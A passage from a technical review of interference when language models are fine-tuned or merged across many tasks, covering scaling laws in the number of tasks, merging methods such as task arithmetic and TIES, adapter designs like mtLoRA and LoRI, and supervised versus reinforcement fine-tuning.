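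A second formula in the same study omits K and counts each token in another language as a fraction of a token in the tested language. With one fraction for all other languages, it had an R² of 0.66 on mixtures left out of the fit. Giving three of the other languages their own fractions raised this to 0.82, so accounting for which languages were in the mixture improved predictions.

The choice of languages could also have affected the exponents in K. Above eight languages, Longpre and colleagues trained on only one mixture at each K, so the number and the choice of languages changed together. The mixture of 50 included languages with little text, such as Samoan and Ewe. With equal shares, training probably repeats that text many times, which the formula in K doesn't account for.

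### A fitted curve for mathematical reasoning

A curve in K also exists for reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 mathematics problems in English, then added translations of them into one to seven other languages. They tested every model on 500 problems in 11 languages.

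For two to eight training languages, average accuracy in per cent followed

56.98 × K^0.02.

Doubling the number of languages therefore adds about 0.8 points. The fit leaves out the English-only model because the first added language had a much larger effect, raising average accuracy by 3.7 of the 5.3 points gained with all eight languages.

| Training languages | Accuracy in English | Average accuracy in the other ten languages |
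|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 55.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 56.4% |
| 8 | 76.6% | 57.8% |

The average score rose, but the English score fell. With eight languages, interference in English was 2.6 points, measured against the English-only model as the single-task baseline. That is only 13 problems out of 500, and the researchers sampled one answer per problem, so some of it may be chance.

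As in Jung and Jung's study, the average isn't a measure of interference, because the test includes languages that the smaller mixtures leave out.

Each added language also brought another 1,000 training examples, but the extra data doesn't explain all of the gain. With 2,000 examples in total, training on English and Russian reached 57.9%, compared with 55.8% for English alone. Translating the same problems into the second language also worked better than using different problems. So these "tasks" have even more in common than languages in pretraining do.

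Yang and colleagues call the curve a descriptive summary, not a universal scaling law. That seems right, since the curve is fitted to only seven points, and with an exponent as small as 0.02, a power law is almost identical to a logarithmic curve over this range. The result may also be specific to reinforcement learning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports much less interference with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. In its analysis, interference depends on the size of the updates in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it depends on how much the model's sampled answers to the same question differ.

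### No law found for joint fine-tuning

Two searches of papers from 2025 onwards found no scaling law in the number of tasks, K, fitted to jointly fine-tuned tasks, though one may still exist. Among the closest results, *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* gives scores at three values of K but no formula. Huang and colleagues tested their theory only at K = 32. Khan derives from theory, without fitting models at different K, that the rank of a shared LoRA adapter must grow roughly in proportion to the number of distinct directions the tasks need.

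*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) proposes a formula for how accurately an agent picks the right skill from a set while it works. In the formula, accuracy falls as the number of skills passes a threshold, and falls further if the skills are similar. It does not predict what happens when one model trains on many tasks.

The language law could still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. It has separate terms for the added demand on capacity and the benefit of added data, and fine-tuning tasks can show both effects. If the data term is large enough at first, adding tasks lowers the loss until the growing capacity term outweighs it. Performance would then peak at some number of tasks, as it did in several of the fine-tuning experiments.

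The fitted values, including the sign of ψ, are much less likely to carry over. Languages express many of the same ideas, so text in one can substitute for text in another. Fine-tuning tasks may have less in common, and some harm performance on others, as training on critiques did for multi-hop questions. With many such tasks, ψ could be positive, meaning that each task needs more data as K grows.

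The capacity exponent could rise or fall. A pretrained model already has many of the features that a new task needs, so each added task should need less extra capacity. But if only a small adapter is trained, the adapter's size may be the limit, and it isn't clear whether N should then count the adapter's parameters or the whole model's. The language experiments don't settle this. Longpre and colleagues trained multilingual models further, but on one language at a time, so K didn't vary.

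The language models also had far more data, training on billions of tokens, while a fine-tuning task may have a few thousand examples that the model sees several times. The law predicts loss, but most users care about accuracy, which need not change in proportion to loss.

A support desk going from 10 tasks to 40 therefore shouldn't assume that a model 1.4 times as large will be enough. It would have to fit the exponents to its own kind of tasks, using several random sets of tasks for each number of tasks, K. For fine-tuned models, the fitted law in K describes merging, where each task is trained separately and the losses arise when the weights are combined.

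## What happens when separately trained adapters are combined?

Merging combines the weights of already trained specialists, such as the support desk's three adapters, by simple arithmetic. It needs neither the original data nor any more training, so it takes very little compute. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) merged nine 72-billion-parameter specialists in less than an hour.

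The arithmetic works on task vectors. A task vector is a specialist's weights minus the base model's, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. For a LoRA adapter it is just the correction BA in each matrix. The merged model is

θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_K).

Setting λ = 1/K gives the plain average of the K specialists. Task arithmetic, the best-known variant, uses whichever of several λ values performs best on held-out data.

### No shared training

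*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) compares merging with joint training when each specialist takes a single gradient step on all of its data. Each task vector is then the task's negative gradient times the step size, so adding the task vectors gives exactly one step of joint training. The two methods diverge after that step because joint training computes each new gradient at the shared parameters, while each specialist computes it at its own.

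A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how combining separately trained updates can fail where joint training succeeds. Task 1 has the loss (x + y − 2)² and task 2 has the loss (x − 2)². Starting from (0, 0), training on task 1 alone moves the parameters to (1, 1), and training on task 2 alone moves them to (2, 0). Joint training also reaches (2, 0), where both losses are zero. The sum of the two task vectors is (3, 1), which gives losses of 4 and 1, and their average is (1.5, 0.5), which gives losses of 0 and 0.25. No scaling factor λ applied to the sum brings both losses to zero. This happens even though the two tasks' gradients point in broadly the same direction at the start, so checking for gradient conflict there would not have revealed the problem.

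Some methods edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES drops the smallest changes, chooses the dominant sign for each parameter and averages only the changes with that sign. If three task vectors change a parameter by +0.5, +0.2 and −0.3, TIES changes it by +0.35. DARE drops a random share of the changes, often 90% or more, and scales up the rest to compensate. Both methods use fixed rules to reduce conflicts, but neither trains the merged model to find a solution like (2, 0).

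Merging more accurate specialists can also produce a less accurate model. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image classifiers averaged 88.4% accuracy after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but merging the less trained ones gave about 3% higher accuracy with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026), simple averaging also did much worse when language-model specialists overfitted, but methods that discard part of each task vector worked best with specialists trained well past the usual stopping point. The right amount of training therefore seems to depend on the merging method.

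### Each task's update shrinks

Averaging weakens every specialist's change. If the task vectors have equal lengths and a mean pairwise cosine of ρ, the average retains this fraction of a task's own change:

(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K.

The same formula gives the alignment of a joint gradient step with each task. For unrelated tasks (ρ = 0), the fraction is 20% with 5 tasks, 6.7% with 15 and 1% with 100. Joint training can make up for this dilution by taking more steps, but a merge happens only once, so the dilution remains.

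A larger λ restores each task's change, but it also adds more of everyone else's. To see the trade-off, suppose the task vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose also that a movement along another task's vector does s times as much damage as missing the same distance along the task's own. If the base model's loss is 1 and the specialist's is 0, the merged model's loss is

(1 − λ)² + s(K − 1)λ².

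The best λ is 1/(1 + s(K − 1)). For s = 0.1:

| K | Best λ | Loss with the best λ | Loss with λ = 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The best λ falls as K grows, but more slowly than 1/K. Plain averaging, which sets λ to 1/K, therefore loses most of what the specialists learned. If s is 1, every direction matters equally and 1/K is the best λ, but it still leaves 93% of the loss at K = 15.

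*Scaling Laws in Model Merging* (Ecsedi, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Georgia Tech, found the same downward trend in the best λ for task arithmetic and TIES. Ecsedi took LoRA specialists for eight image datasets and merged all 247 combinations of two or more, for two sizes of vision model. Because Ecsedi tested every combination, the order of adding tasks can't affect the curve. However, there are 70 combinations of four specialists and only one of eight, so the result for eight depends on that one set.

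The thesis also tested KnOTS, a method that Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*. They observed that LoRA-tuned weights are less aligned than fully fine-tuned weights, which may be why they merge less well. KnOTS expresses all the updates in a common set of directions before merging them. On the smaller vision model, TIES with KnOTS did 4.07% better than TIES alone, and KnOTS's advantage grew with the number of specialists. Ecsedi is also an author of the KnOTS paper, so an independent test would be useful.

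With a suitable λ, accuracy usually declines gradually as the number of tasks grows. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports that task arithmetic averages 71.1%, 65.4% and 61.3% accuracy on 8, 14 and 20 image tasks with a small vision model, and 84.8%, 79.6% and 74.0% with a larger one. The sets contain different tasks, so some of the decline may come from harder datasets.

Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, attribute the decline to "rank collapse", in which a few directions come to dominate the merged update. Averaging K specialists that share some changes would have this effect, because the shared part keeps its full size while the part unique to each shrinks towards 1/K of its size. Strengthening the weaker directions improved merges of up to 20 specialists by more than 10%.

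The accuracy of merged language models can also level off without falling sharply as more adapters are added. In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged 2 to 10 LoRA adapters using methods that search for a good combination. With one of these methods, accuracy on commonsense questions was 64.5% with two adapters, 71.1% with six and 69.9% with ten.

### From 88.2% to 2.0%

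The abstract of *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, in which Tian, Ledent and Sun present a method called mtLoRA, reports that accuracy on DOTA, a set of aerial images, fell from 88.2% to 2.0% when the number of tasks rose from 5 to 15. This drop comes from naively averaging the adapters, not from joint training.

| Dataset | K | Single adapters | Averaged adapters | Reported "conflict score" | Relative loss of accuracy |
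|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 5 | 94.5% | 88.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| DOTA | 10 | 94.5% | 12.0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| DOTA | 15 | 94.5% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| iNat2018 | 25 | 87.0% | 1.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| iNat2018 | 100 | 87.0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Dolly-15k | 4 | 45.5% | 46.1% | −1.5% | −1.3% |
| Dolly-15k | 8 | 45.5% | 40.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Dolly-15k | 16 | 45.5% | 16.0% | 64.7% | 64.8% |

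The last column is one minus the averaged accuracy divided by the single-adapter accuracy. For DOTA with five tasks, 1 − 88.2/94.5 = 6.7%. This column matches the conflict score almost exactly in every row, and the small differences for Dolly-15k could come from rounding. The rising conflict score is therefore another measure of the fall in accuracy, not separate evidence that gradients conflict more as tasks are added.

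The paper defines the score as an average cosine between the tasks' gradients, but that definition can't produce these numbers. With 15 tasks, the mean cosine can't fall below −1/14, so the average conflict can't exceed about 7%, far below the reported 97.9%.

The 1/K weighting probably explains part of the collapse, since it leaves each adapter with only a small fraction of its effect. Accuracy can also fall suddenly even when an update weakens gradually, because an answer changes only when another option scores higher than the correct one.

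But dilution alone doesn't explain the Dolly-15k result. Tian and colleagues trained on 16 clusters of instructions and tested on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Shrinking every adapter should bring the model back towards its base version, and a working base model should score higher than 16.0%. The averaged model may have stopped giving answers in a usable form, or the adapters may have done real damage to one another, but we can't determine which from the accuracy figures.

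### Routing the same number of tasks

A router is a small network that looks at each input and decides how much weight to give each adapter. With learned routing, 15 DOTA tasks work well:

| Dataset | K | Single adapters | Averaged | HydraLoRA | mtLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 15 | 94.5% | 2.0% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| iNat2018 | 25 | 87.0% | 1.0% | 78.3% | 81.5% |
| Dolly-15k | 16 | 45.5% | 16.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |

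mtLoRA builds on HydraLoRA, an earlier method that uses one shared matrix A and a separate matrix B for each task. With mtLoRA, the gap to single adapters on DOTA is 2.8 to 5.5 points instead of 92.5.

This comparison changes two things at once, because HydraLoRA and mtLoRA choose weights for each input and also train the router and adapters together on data from all the tasks. That training makes them a form of joint training with some private parameters rather than merging.

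The choice of weights matters on DOTA, where HydraLoRA scored 18.0% with equal weights. LoRAHub, which was designed to learn how to combine existing adapters, scored 88.9%, so good weights may be enough to combine adapters well on this task.

In another of the experiments, however, the router spread its weight almost evenly across the adapters. Tian and colleagues trained 16 adapters on a mixture of Flan tasks and tested them on BBH, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. The router's average entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads the weight, was 2.62. Sixteen equal weights would give 2.77 if the paper uses natural logarithms, so the spread was equivalent to using about 14 of the 16 adapters equally. The model still scored 38.0%, slightly above the version with a more basic set-up, so adapters that are trained together can apparently be mixed without much harm.

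mtLoRA makes three changes to HydraLoRA:

- It adds the adapter's output alongside a whole attention or feed-forward block, instead of changing individual matrices inside the attention block.
- It pushes the adapters' weaker directions towards right angles but leaves the strongest ones free to overlap. The top fifth of directions had 89% alignment between tasks, against 3% for the bottom half.
- It lets the router give an adapter different weights for different groups of features.

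Moving the adapters to the block level accounts for 2.1 points of the 2.8-point average gain across four benchmarks. The third change doesn't always help. On DOTA, the method scored 91.7% without it and 91.0% with it.

### Gradient cosines that point both ways

Tian and colleagues argue that block-level adapters work better because they reduce gradient conflict. Attention weights must add up to one, so if a finance task needs "bank" to attend to "money" and a geography task needs it to attend to "river", raising one weight lowers the other. An adapter outside the attention block can add both features independently.

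To test this, the paper measured gradient cosines on Dolly-15k for 5,000 random pairs of examples from different tasks. The mean was −0.054 with adapters inside the attention block and −0.013 with adapters at the block level, which the paper describes as a 76% reduction in conflict. Individual cosines varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.201 and 0.169. If they were roughly normally distributed, the share of conflicting pairs (those with negative cosines) fell only from about 61% to 53%.

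A second measurement, on nine groups of Flan tasks, gave a mean cosine of 0.579 for adapters inside the attention block and 0.540 for adapters at the block level. Both means are positive, so the tasks agreed on average, and the block-level adapters made them agree slightly less, although the paper again interprets the lower value as less conflict.

Block-level adapters raised the cosine on Dolly-15k and lowered it on Flan, but accuracy improved in both cases. It rose from 41.6% to 43.7% after training on Dolly-15k, and from 35.5% to 37.9% on BBH after training on Flan. Reduced conflict alone can't explain both improvements.

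One defence is that both means moved towards zero, and the paper's training penalty treats any overlap between adapters as either conflict or redundancy. But this fits poorly with the paper's other argument, that overlap in the strongest directions is useful shared knowledge. Block-level adapters may simply perform better for reasons that have little to do with conflict between tasks.

### A scaling law for merged models

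Wang, Gu and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about adding specialists. They fitted

expected loss = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b),

where k is the number of merged models and N is the size of each. L∞(N) is a floor that falls as models get larger. A(N)/(k + b) is the remaining loss that disappears as k grows, and b is a small correction. Loss falls with every added specialist, quickly at first.

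Researchers trained specialists from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The specialists covered nine domains: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. The researchers combined the specialists using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, producing 10,866 merged models. For base models up to 8 billion parameters, they tested every combination of specialists. For larger ones, they tested only a sample of combinations, because sampling had closely reproduced the full curve on the smallest model.

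The 1/k comes from averaging. Each task vector has a part shared by all the domains and a part of its own. Averaging k randomly chosen vectors keeps the shared part, while the expected squared size of the rest falls as 1/k. Near the centre, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, so the excess loss also falls as 1/k. The argument requires the weights to add up to a fixed total, so that each specialist's weight shrinks as more are added, as in mtLoRA's averages.

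The law is compatible with mtLoRA's collapse because Wang, Gu and colleagues averaged the loss over all nine domains, regardless of which specialists were in the merge. With k = 1, for example, they tested an algebra specialist on biology, chemistry and code as well as algebra.

Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and two domains have losses (x − 1)² and (x − 3)². The specialists trained on each domain have x = 1 and x = 3. Each has a loss of 0 on its own domain and 4 on the other, for an average of 2. Averaging their parameters gives a merged model with x = 2, which has a loss of 1 on both domains. Merging halves the average loss, but the merged model does worse on each domain than that domain's specialist.

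### What happens to a specialist's own skill

The same paper's benchmark scores for Llama 3.1 8B show this in a real model. They cover every combination of five specialists, merged with task arithmetic. The table averages the scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, separately for merges with and without the mathematics specialist. (The paper's key appears to swap some specialists' names, so this is the one that scored highest on mathematics.)

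| Models merged | All combinations | With the mathematics specialist | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 83.5% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 79.0% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 73.1% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 64.7% | 69.2% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 67.9% | 67.9% | – |

The average over all combinations rises by 31 points, partly because larger merges are more likely to include the mathematics specialist, which is in one merge in five at k = 1 and every merge at k = 5. Merges without that specialist also improve. But in merges that include it, each additional model lowers the score, by 15.6 points in total. This drop is the merged equivalent of interference, S − J, and it grows with k.

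The other skills show similar losses. Between the best specialist and the five-way merge, scores fell from 54.5% to 25.1% for following instructions, from 54.3% to 42.1% for programming, and from 81.6% to 42.8% for refusing harmful requests.

mtLoRA's table resembles the column with the mathematics specialist, because it compares the averaged model with single adapters. The decline is much steeper there, possibly because the tasks have less in common. All the training solutions for the nine domains came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, so those specialists probably learned a similar style of reasoning, and averaging preserves that. The law also predicts loss, and Wang, Gu and colleagues don't claim that accuracy follows their formula.

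Even the loss shows some interference between domains. In the 32-billion-parameter model, adding a science specialist usually lowered the loss on other sciences, but adding a mathematics specialist slightly raised the loss on science.

### How far the law can be trusted

The formula explains more than 98% of the variation in loss across the fitted points, but much of that variation comes from model size. Going from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters cut the loss by 42% at k = 9, while going from one specialist to nine cut it by about 13% in the larger model. Fits at a single model size are a better test of the k term. On two Llama models, the formula explained 99.9% and 99.5% of the variation, although each fit used only nine points.

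When fitted to results for one, two and four specialists, the formula also predicted the rest of the curve well. Across domains and model sizes, combining five specialists typically gave 85% of the improvement from combining nine, and combining six gave 90%.

That rule of thumb may not hold for a more varied collection. The researchers later merged up to 16 specialists, adding Japanese, Korean, medicine and emotion, among others. The average loss was 0.777 with two specialists, 0.687 with eight and 0.644 with all 16. The formula still fits these numbers, but only if b is about 6, whereas the theory predicts a value near zero. Going from two specialists to eight gave only two-thirds of the total improvement, and the loss was still falling at 16.

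## Can adapter design or the training method keep tasks apart?

A team that trains tasks jointly can decide in advance which parameters the tasks share. If all tasks use one LoRA adapter, every example can change every trainable parameter, so training on one task can improve or harm performance on the others. Separate adapters prevent interference, but then a task with few examples gets no benefit from the other tasks' data.

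Many designs fall in between. Some add a small private part for each task to a shared adapter. Others train several adapters, called experts, together with a router. The table shows how many trainable parameters 16 tasks need for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, excluding the router.

| Design | Trainable numbers | Added by one more task |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0 |
| Eight routed experts, rank 4 | 262,144 | 0 |
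| Shared adapter with three B matrices and a small private part, rank 16 | 266,288 | 259 |
| Shared A, private B, rank 16 | 1,114,112 | 65,536 |
| Separate adapters, rank 16 | 2,097,152 | 131,072 |

A single shared adapter also takes the least compute to run. A team can add the adapter's correction BA to the frozen weights once, and the model then runs at its original speed. If the correction depends on the task or the input, each request takes extra computation.

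### A small private part for each task

Yang, Muhtar and colleagues (2025), in *MTL-LoRA*, keep most of the adapter shared. For an input x from task t, the layer computes

Wx + Σᵢ pₜᵢBᵢΛₜAx.

The shared matrix A reduces the input to r numbers. A small r × r matrix Λₜ, specific to task t, recombines them. Several shared matrices Bᵢ then turn the result into changes in the layer's output, and task t's weights pₜᵢ set how much each Bᵢ counts. The model needs a task label for each request, so the support desk might still need a router.

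The researchers compared this design with other adapters on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on 14 advertising tasks. The advertising scores measure how well the model ranks relevant advertisements above irrelevant ones. All scores are out of 100.

| Tasks and model | Separate LoRA | One joint LoRA | Routed experts (MoELoRA) | MTL-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, K = 8, LLaMA2-7B | 87.48 | 88.87 | 88.44 | 89.96 |
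| GLUE, K = 8, MPT-7B | 87.29 | 88.93 | 88.20 | 89.50 |
| Advertising, K = 14, LLaMA2-7B | 87.14 | 87.22 | 87.55 | 87.71 |
| Advertising, K = 14, MPT-7B | 87.12 | 86.50 | 87.41 | 87.62 |

On GLUE, the joint LoRA adapter beat the separate ones on all eight tasks with both models, so there was no interference for a better design to remove. The joint adapter had twice as many parameters as each separate one, which may have helped. MTL-LoRA still scored 1.1 points higher than joint LoRA with LLaMA2, but about 70% of that gain came from two tasks, judging grammar and spotting paraphrases.

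The advertising tasks with MPT-7B are a better test. On all 14 tasks, joint LoRA scored below separate adapters and MTL-LoRA scored above them, but the average interference was only 0.62 points. The paper says joint LoRA consistently beat separate adapters on this dataset, but its MPT-7B results contradict that.

The private matrices account for less of the gain than one would expect from the design. With LLaMA2 on GLUE, removing them lowered the score by 0.4 points. Keeping them but using only one shared B gave 88.86, practically the same as plain joint LoRA. Most of the gain therefore depended on having several shared matrices that each task could combine in its own way.

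Yang and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could identify the advertising task from an adapter's output. With LLaMA2, the classifier's F1 score was 0.79 for MTL-LoRA and 0.39 for joint LoRA. The score for joint LoRA was also 0.39 with MPT, yet joint LoRA did slightly better than separate adapters with one model and worse with the other, so blending the tasks' features isn't in itself a sign of interference.

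The experiments cover 4, 8 and 14 tasks, but each on a different benchmark, so they don't test how performance changes with the number of tasks. A gain at one task count can't show that interference grows more slowly as tasks are added.

### Do experts need to be orthogonal?

Wang and colleagues argue that giving each task its own part of the model doesn't really isolate it. They describe interference as conflicting gradients over shared parameters. In their measurements on 15 tasks, most of the neurons and parameters that one task relied on also mattered to others. A routed design still used many of the same experts for different tasks.

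Their method, BADIT, tries to separate reusable "basic abilities" instead of tasks. It works in two stages:

1. Write each pretrained weight matrix as a sum of simple rank-1 pieces, using singular value decomposition. Take the 32 largest pieces, divide them into eight experts of rank 4, and freeze the rest of the matrix.
2. During training, compute the gradient of each piece. Regroup the pieces so that those with similar gradients share an expert, while the gradients of different experts stay close to right angles.

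The researchers tested it on six models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. The 15 tasks came from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with at most 1,000 training examples each. These are the average scores over the six models:

| Method | Joint training | Sequential training |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.8 | 45.9 |
| Routed experts (LoRAMoE) | 52.8 | 46.5 |
| GainLoRA | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| BADIT | 54.7 | 48.9 |

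The paper highlights a gain of 2.68 points over GainLoRA, an earlier method that controls how much each adapter contributes. That figure matches the results for sequential training. In joint training, the average gain is about 2.1 points.

The paper also compares each joint model with single-task models trained by the same method. With plain LoRA, the joint model scored an average of 1.1 points lower than the single-task models. With BADIT, it scored 0.7 points higher. The single-task models averaged about 54.0 under both methods, so BADIT's advantage doesn't come from a weaker baseline. BADIT takes about 22% longer to train than LoRAMoE.

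LoRAMoE has experts and a router but performed no better on average than one LoRA adapter. *Align, Don't Divide* (2025) reports that a simpler design whose heads, or output branches, remained similar outperformed complex multi-adapter systems. This is evidence against trying to make every component different, since useful features may be the ones that tasks share.

BADIT's results don't settle this disagreement. Removing the regrouping step lowered Qwen3-8B's joint score from 55.87 to 54.85, so the step seems to help. But Wang and colleagues also found that most shared parameters received gradients of the same sign from different tasks. This suggests that sharing was mostly harmless at the level of individual parameters, and that avoiding conflict may not be why BADIT works.

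The choice between joint and sequential training mattered more than the choice of adapter. Plain LoRA trained jointly scored 3.9 points higher than BADIT trained in sequence. All the experiments used 15 tasks, so it is unclear whether eight experts would also be best for 5 or 50 tasks.

### Orthogonal adapters can still interfere

*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) makes adapters nearly orthogonal by design. Each task gets its own frozen random matrix A, and training changes only B. Random directions in a large space are usually nearly orthogonal, so the trained adapters are too. A sparser version, LoRI-S, trains only 10% of the entries in B, which leaves 4.4 million trainable parameters in Llama-3-8B, compared with 84 million for ordinary LoRA.

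This tests merging, since the researchers trained the four adapters separately. The table shows Llama-3-8B's scores before and after merging, using the version of LoRI that trains all of B.

| Skill | LoRA alone | LoRA merged | LoRI alone | LoRI merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 87.1 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
| School mathematics | 64.4 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| Programming, ten attempts | 50.8 | 22.3 | 63.2 | 62.2 |
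| Refusing harmful requests | 91.6 | 84.4 | 92.8 | 86.6 |

LoRI almost eliminated the large loss in programming. But on language understanding and mathematics, its scores fell slightly more than ordinary LoRA's and ended lower, even though its adapters were nearly orthogonal.

Two adapters can interfere even when their weight corrections are orthogonal. Suppose one adapter adds the first input to a layer's output and another adds the second input to the same output. They change different weights, so the inner product of their corrections is zero. But if both inputs equal 1, each adapter alone adds 1 to the output, and together they add 2. The two corrections combine in this way whenever both inputs are nonzero.

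Dilution also contributes. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on each LoRI-S adapter from 0.2 to 0.4, the mathematics score rose from 37.0 to 49.8 but the programming score fell from 56.5 to 33.3, so no single weight was best for both.

LoRI was more successful in sequential training. After training on safety and then on language understanding, a plain LoRA model refused 48.4% of harmful requests, while LoRI-S refused 97.5%. The benefit depended on the second task, since plain LoRA still refused 94.7% when that task was mathematics. The language dataset was much larger, with about 170,000 examples.

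The paper reports merging results for both three and four adapters. LoRI scored 59.6 on mathematics when the safety adapter was left out and at best 55.8 with all four, but one added task isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The training method may matter more than adapter design. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce a supplied answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and a reward determines which become more likely.

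*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares the two on four tasks. For sequential training, the researchers taught the model mathematics, then science, code and logic puzzles. These are the accuracies for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tuned with LoRA:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| Supervised, joint | 84.6 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
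| Supervised, sequential | 78.2 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement, joint | 85.2 | 43.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement, sequential | 86.6 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 43.0 |

The paper summarises the sequential results as an average relative fall of 23.1% with supervised training and an average relative gain of 24.9% with reinforcement learning. About three-quarters of the fall comes from logic, where accuracy dropped by 71%.

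The sequential model scored 9.0 on logic, while a model with supervised training on logic alone scored 35.0. Logic was the last task, so no later task could have overwritten it. The low score therefore mostly reflects intransigence, a failure to learn the task, rather than forgetting. Supervised training on science alone had lowered logic accuracy to 10.0, so earlier stages may have done damage that the final stage couldn't repair.

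Supervised training and reinforcement learning also differed in how training on a single task affected the others. On average, supervised training raised accuracy on the trained task by 4.0 points and lowered it on the others by 5.1, while reinforcement learning raised it by 6.8 points on the trained task and 2.3 on the others. The side effects of supervised training varied, though, and supervised training on code raised science accuracy by 3.5 points.

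The difference between the methods nearly disappears in joint training. The next table shows the average change in points over six benchmarks, compared with models trained on one task by the same method. Merging here means adding the four separate updates.

| Model | Method | Joint | Sequential | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, full fine-tuning | Supervised | −0.3 | −13.8 | −14.7 |
| 1.5 billion, full fine-tuning | Reinforcement | −0.3 | +1.0 | −2.7 |
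| 7 billion, full fine-tuning | Supervised | +0.9 | −15.4 | −20.2 |
| 7 billion, full fine-tuning | Reinforcement | −0.9 | +1.1 | −3.1 |
| 1.5 billion, LoRA | Supervised | −1.5 | −10.8 | −14.5 |
| 1.5 billion, LoRA | Reinforcement | −1.8 | +1.2 | −1.1 |

Joint supervised training caused no more interference than joint reinforcement learning, and the larger model showed positive transfer. The paper's title therefore describes sequential training and merging much better than joint training. A team that already trains its tasks together might choose reinforcement learning for its higher scores, but these results don't suggest that it would reduce interference.

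The two methods also used different training data and learning rates. The supervised answers appear to come from more than one teacher model, so differences in style between the tasks' answers may have made the supervised updates harder to combine.

### Why reinforcement updates might not collide

The weight updates had an average length of 7.4 with supervised training and about 0.03 with reinforcement learning. About 93% of the parameters changed by more than 0.00001 with supervised training, compared with about 20% with reinforcement learning. The cosines between different tasks' updates were also far closer to zero with reinforcement learning.

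*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* explains this with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in its main experiments. For each prompt, the model generates 16 answers. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage, Aₖ, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages add up to zero. The gradient is the average of AₖSₖ, where Sₖ is the direction that makes answer k more likely.

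Anything that all the Sₖ have in common cancels out. Suppose there are two answers, with S₁ = (10, 1) and S₂ = (10, −1), and only the first is correct. Their advantages are 1 and −1, so the gradient is half of (10, 1) − (10, −1), which is (0, 1). Supervised training on the correct answer would use all of (10, 1), including the large first component, which both answers share.

From this, the researchers derive limits on the expected inner product of two tasks' gradients:

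- Supervised: |⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩| ≤ MᵢMⱼ
- Reinforcement: |⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩| ≤ VᵢVⱼ

M² bounds the average squared length of S for the supplied answers, and V² bounds the average variance of S among answers to the same prompt. In a sample of 200 examples per task, the typical length of S in supervised training was about 7.1, while its typical deviation within a group in reinforcement learning was about 0.01. The limit on interference is therefore much lower for reinforcement learning.

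But these limits apply whether gradients agree or conflict, and they don't show that supervised gradients come close to their limit. Another derivation in the paper assumes that all answers share one dominant direction and concludes that supervised gradients from different tasks are almost parallel. If so, a small step for one task should help the others. The theory explains why supervised updates might overlap, but not why that overlap should be harmful.

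### Compatible tasks or just small updates?

A cosine near zero between task updates is weak evidence that the tasks are compatible, because unrelated updates are usually close to orthogonal. LoRI's nearly orthogonal adapters still lost 7.4 points on mathematics when merged. The reinforcement learning updates also lost about 3 points on average in the fully tuned models.

The small size of the reinforcement learning updates may explain more than their direction does. They were about 250 times shorter than the supervised updates, so they might do little harm even if they pointed in bad directions. Comparing supervised and reinforcement learning updates of equal length would help separate the two effects.

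These updates were small, but they did teach their tasks. The best evidence that they are compatible comes from removing one task's update from the merged model. In the fully tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on that task by 7.1 points on average and raised it on the others by only 0.6. Each update therefore mostly affected its own task, which cosine similarity alone couldn't have shown.

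Other tasks were less compatible. When the researchers merged a model trained on logic games such as Sudoku with the mathematics model, performance fell by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games. Merging the games model with the code model caused similar losses.

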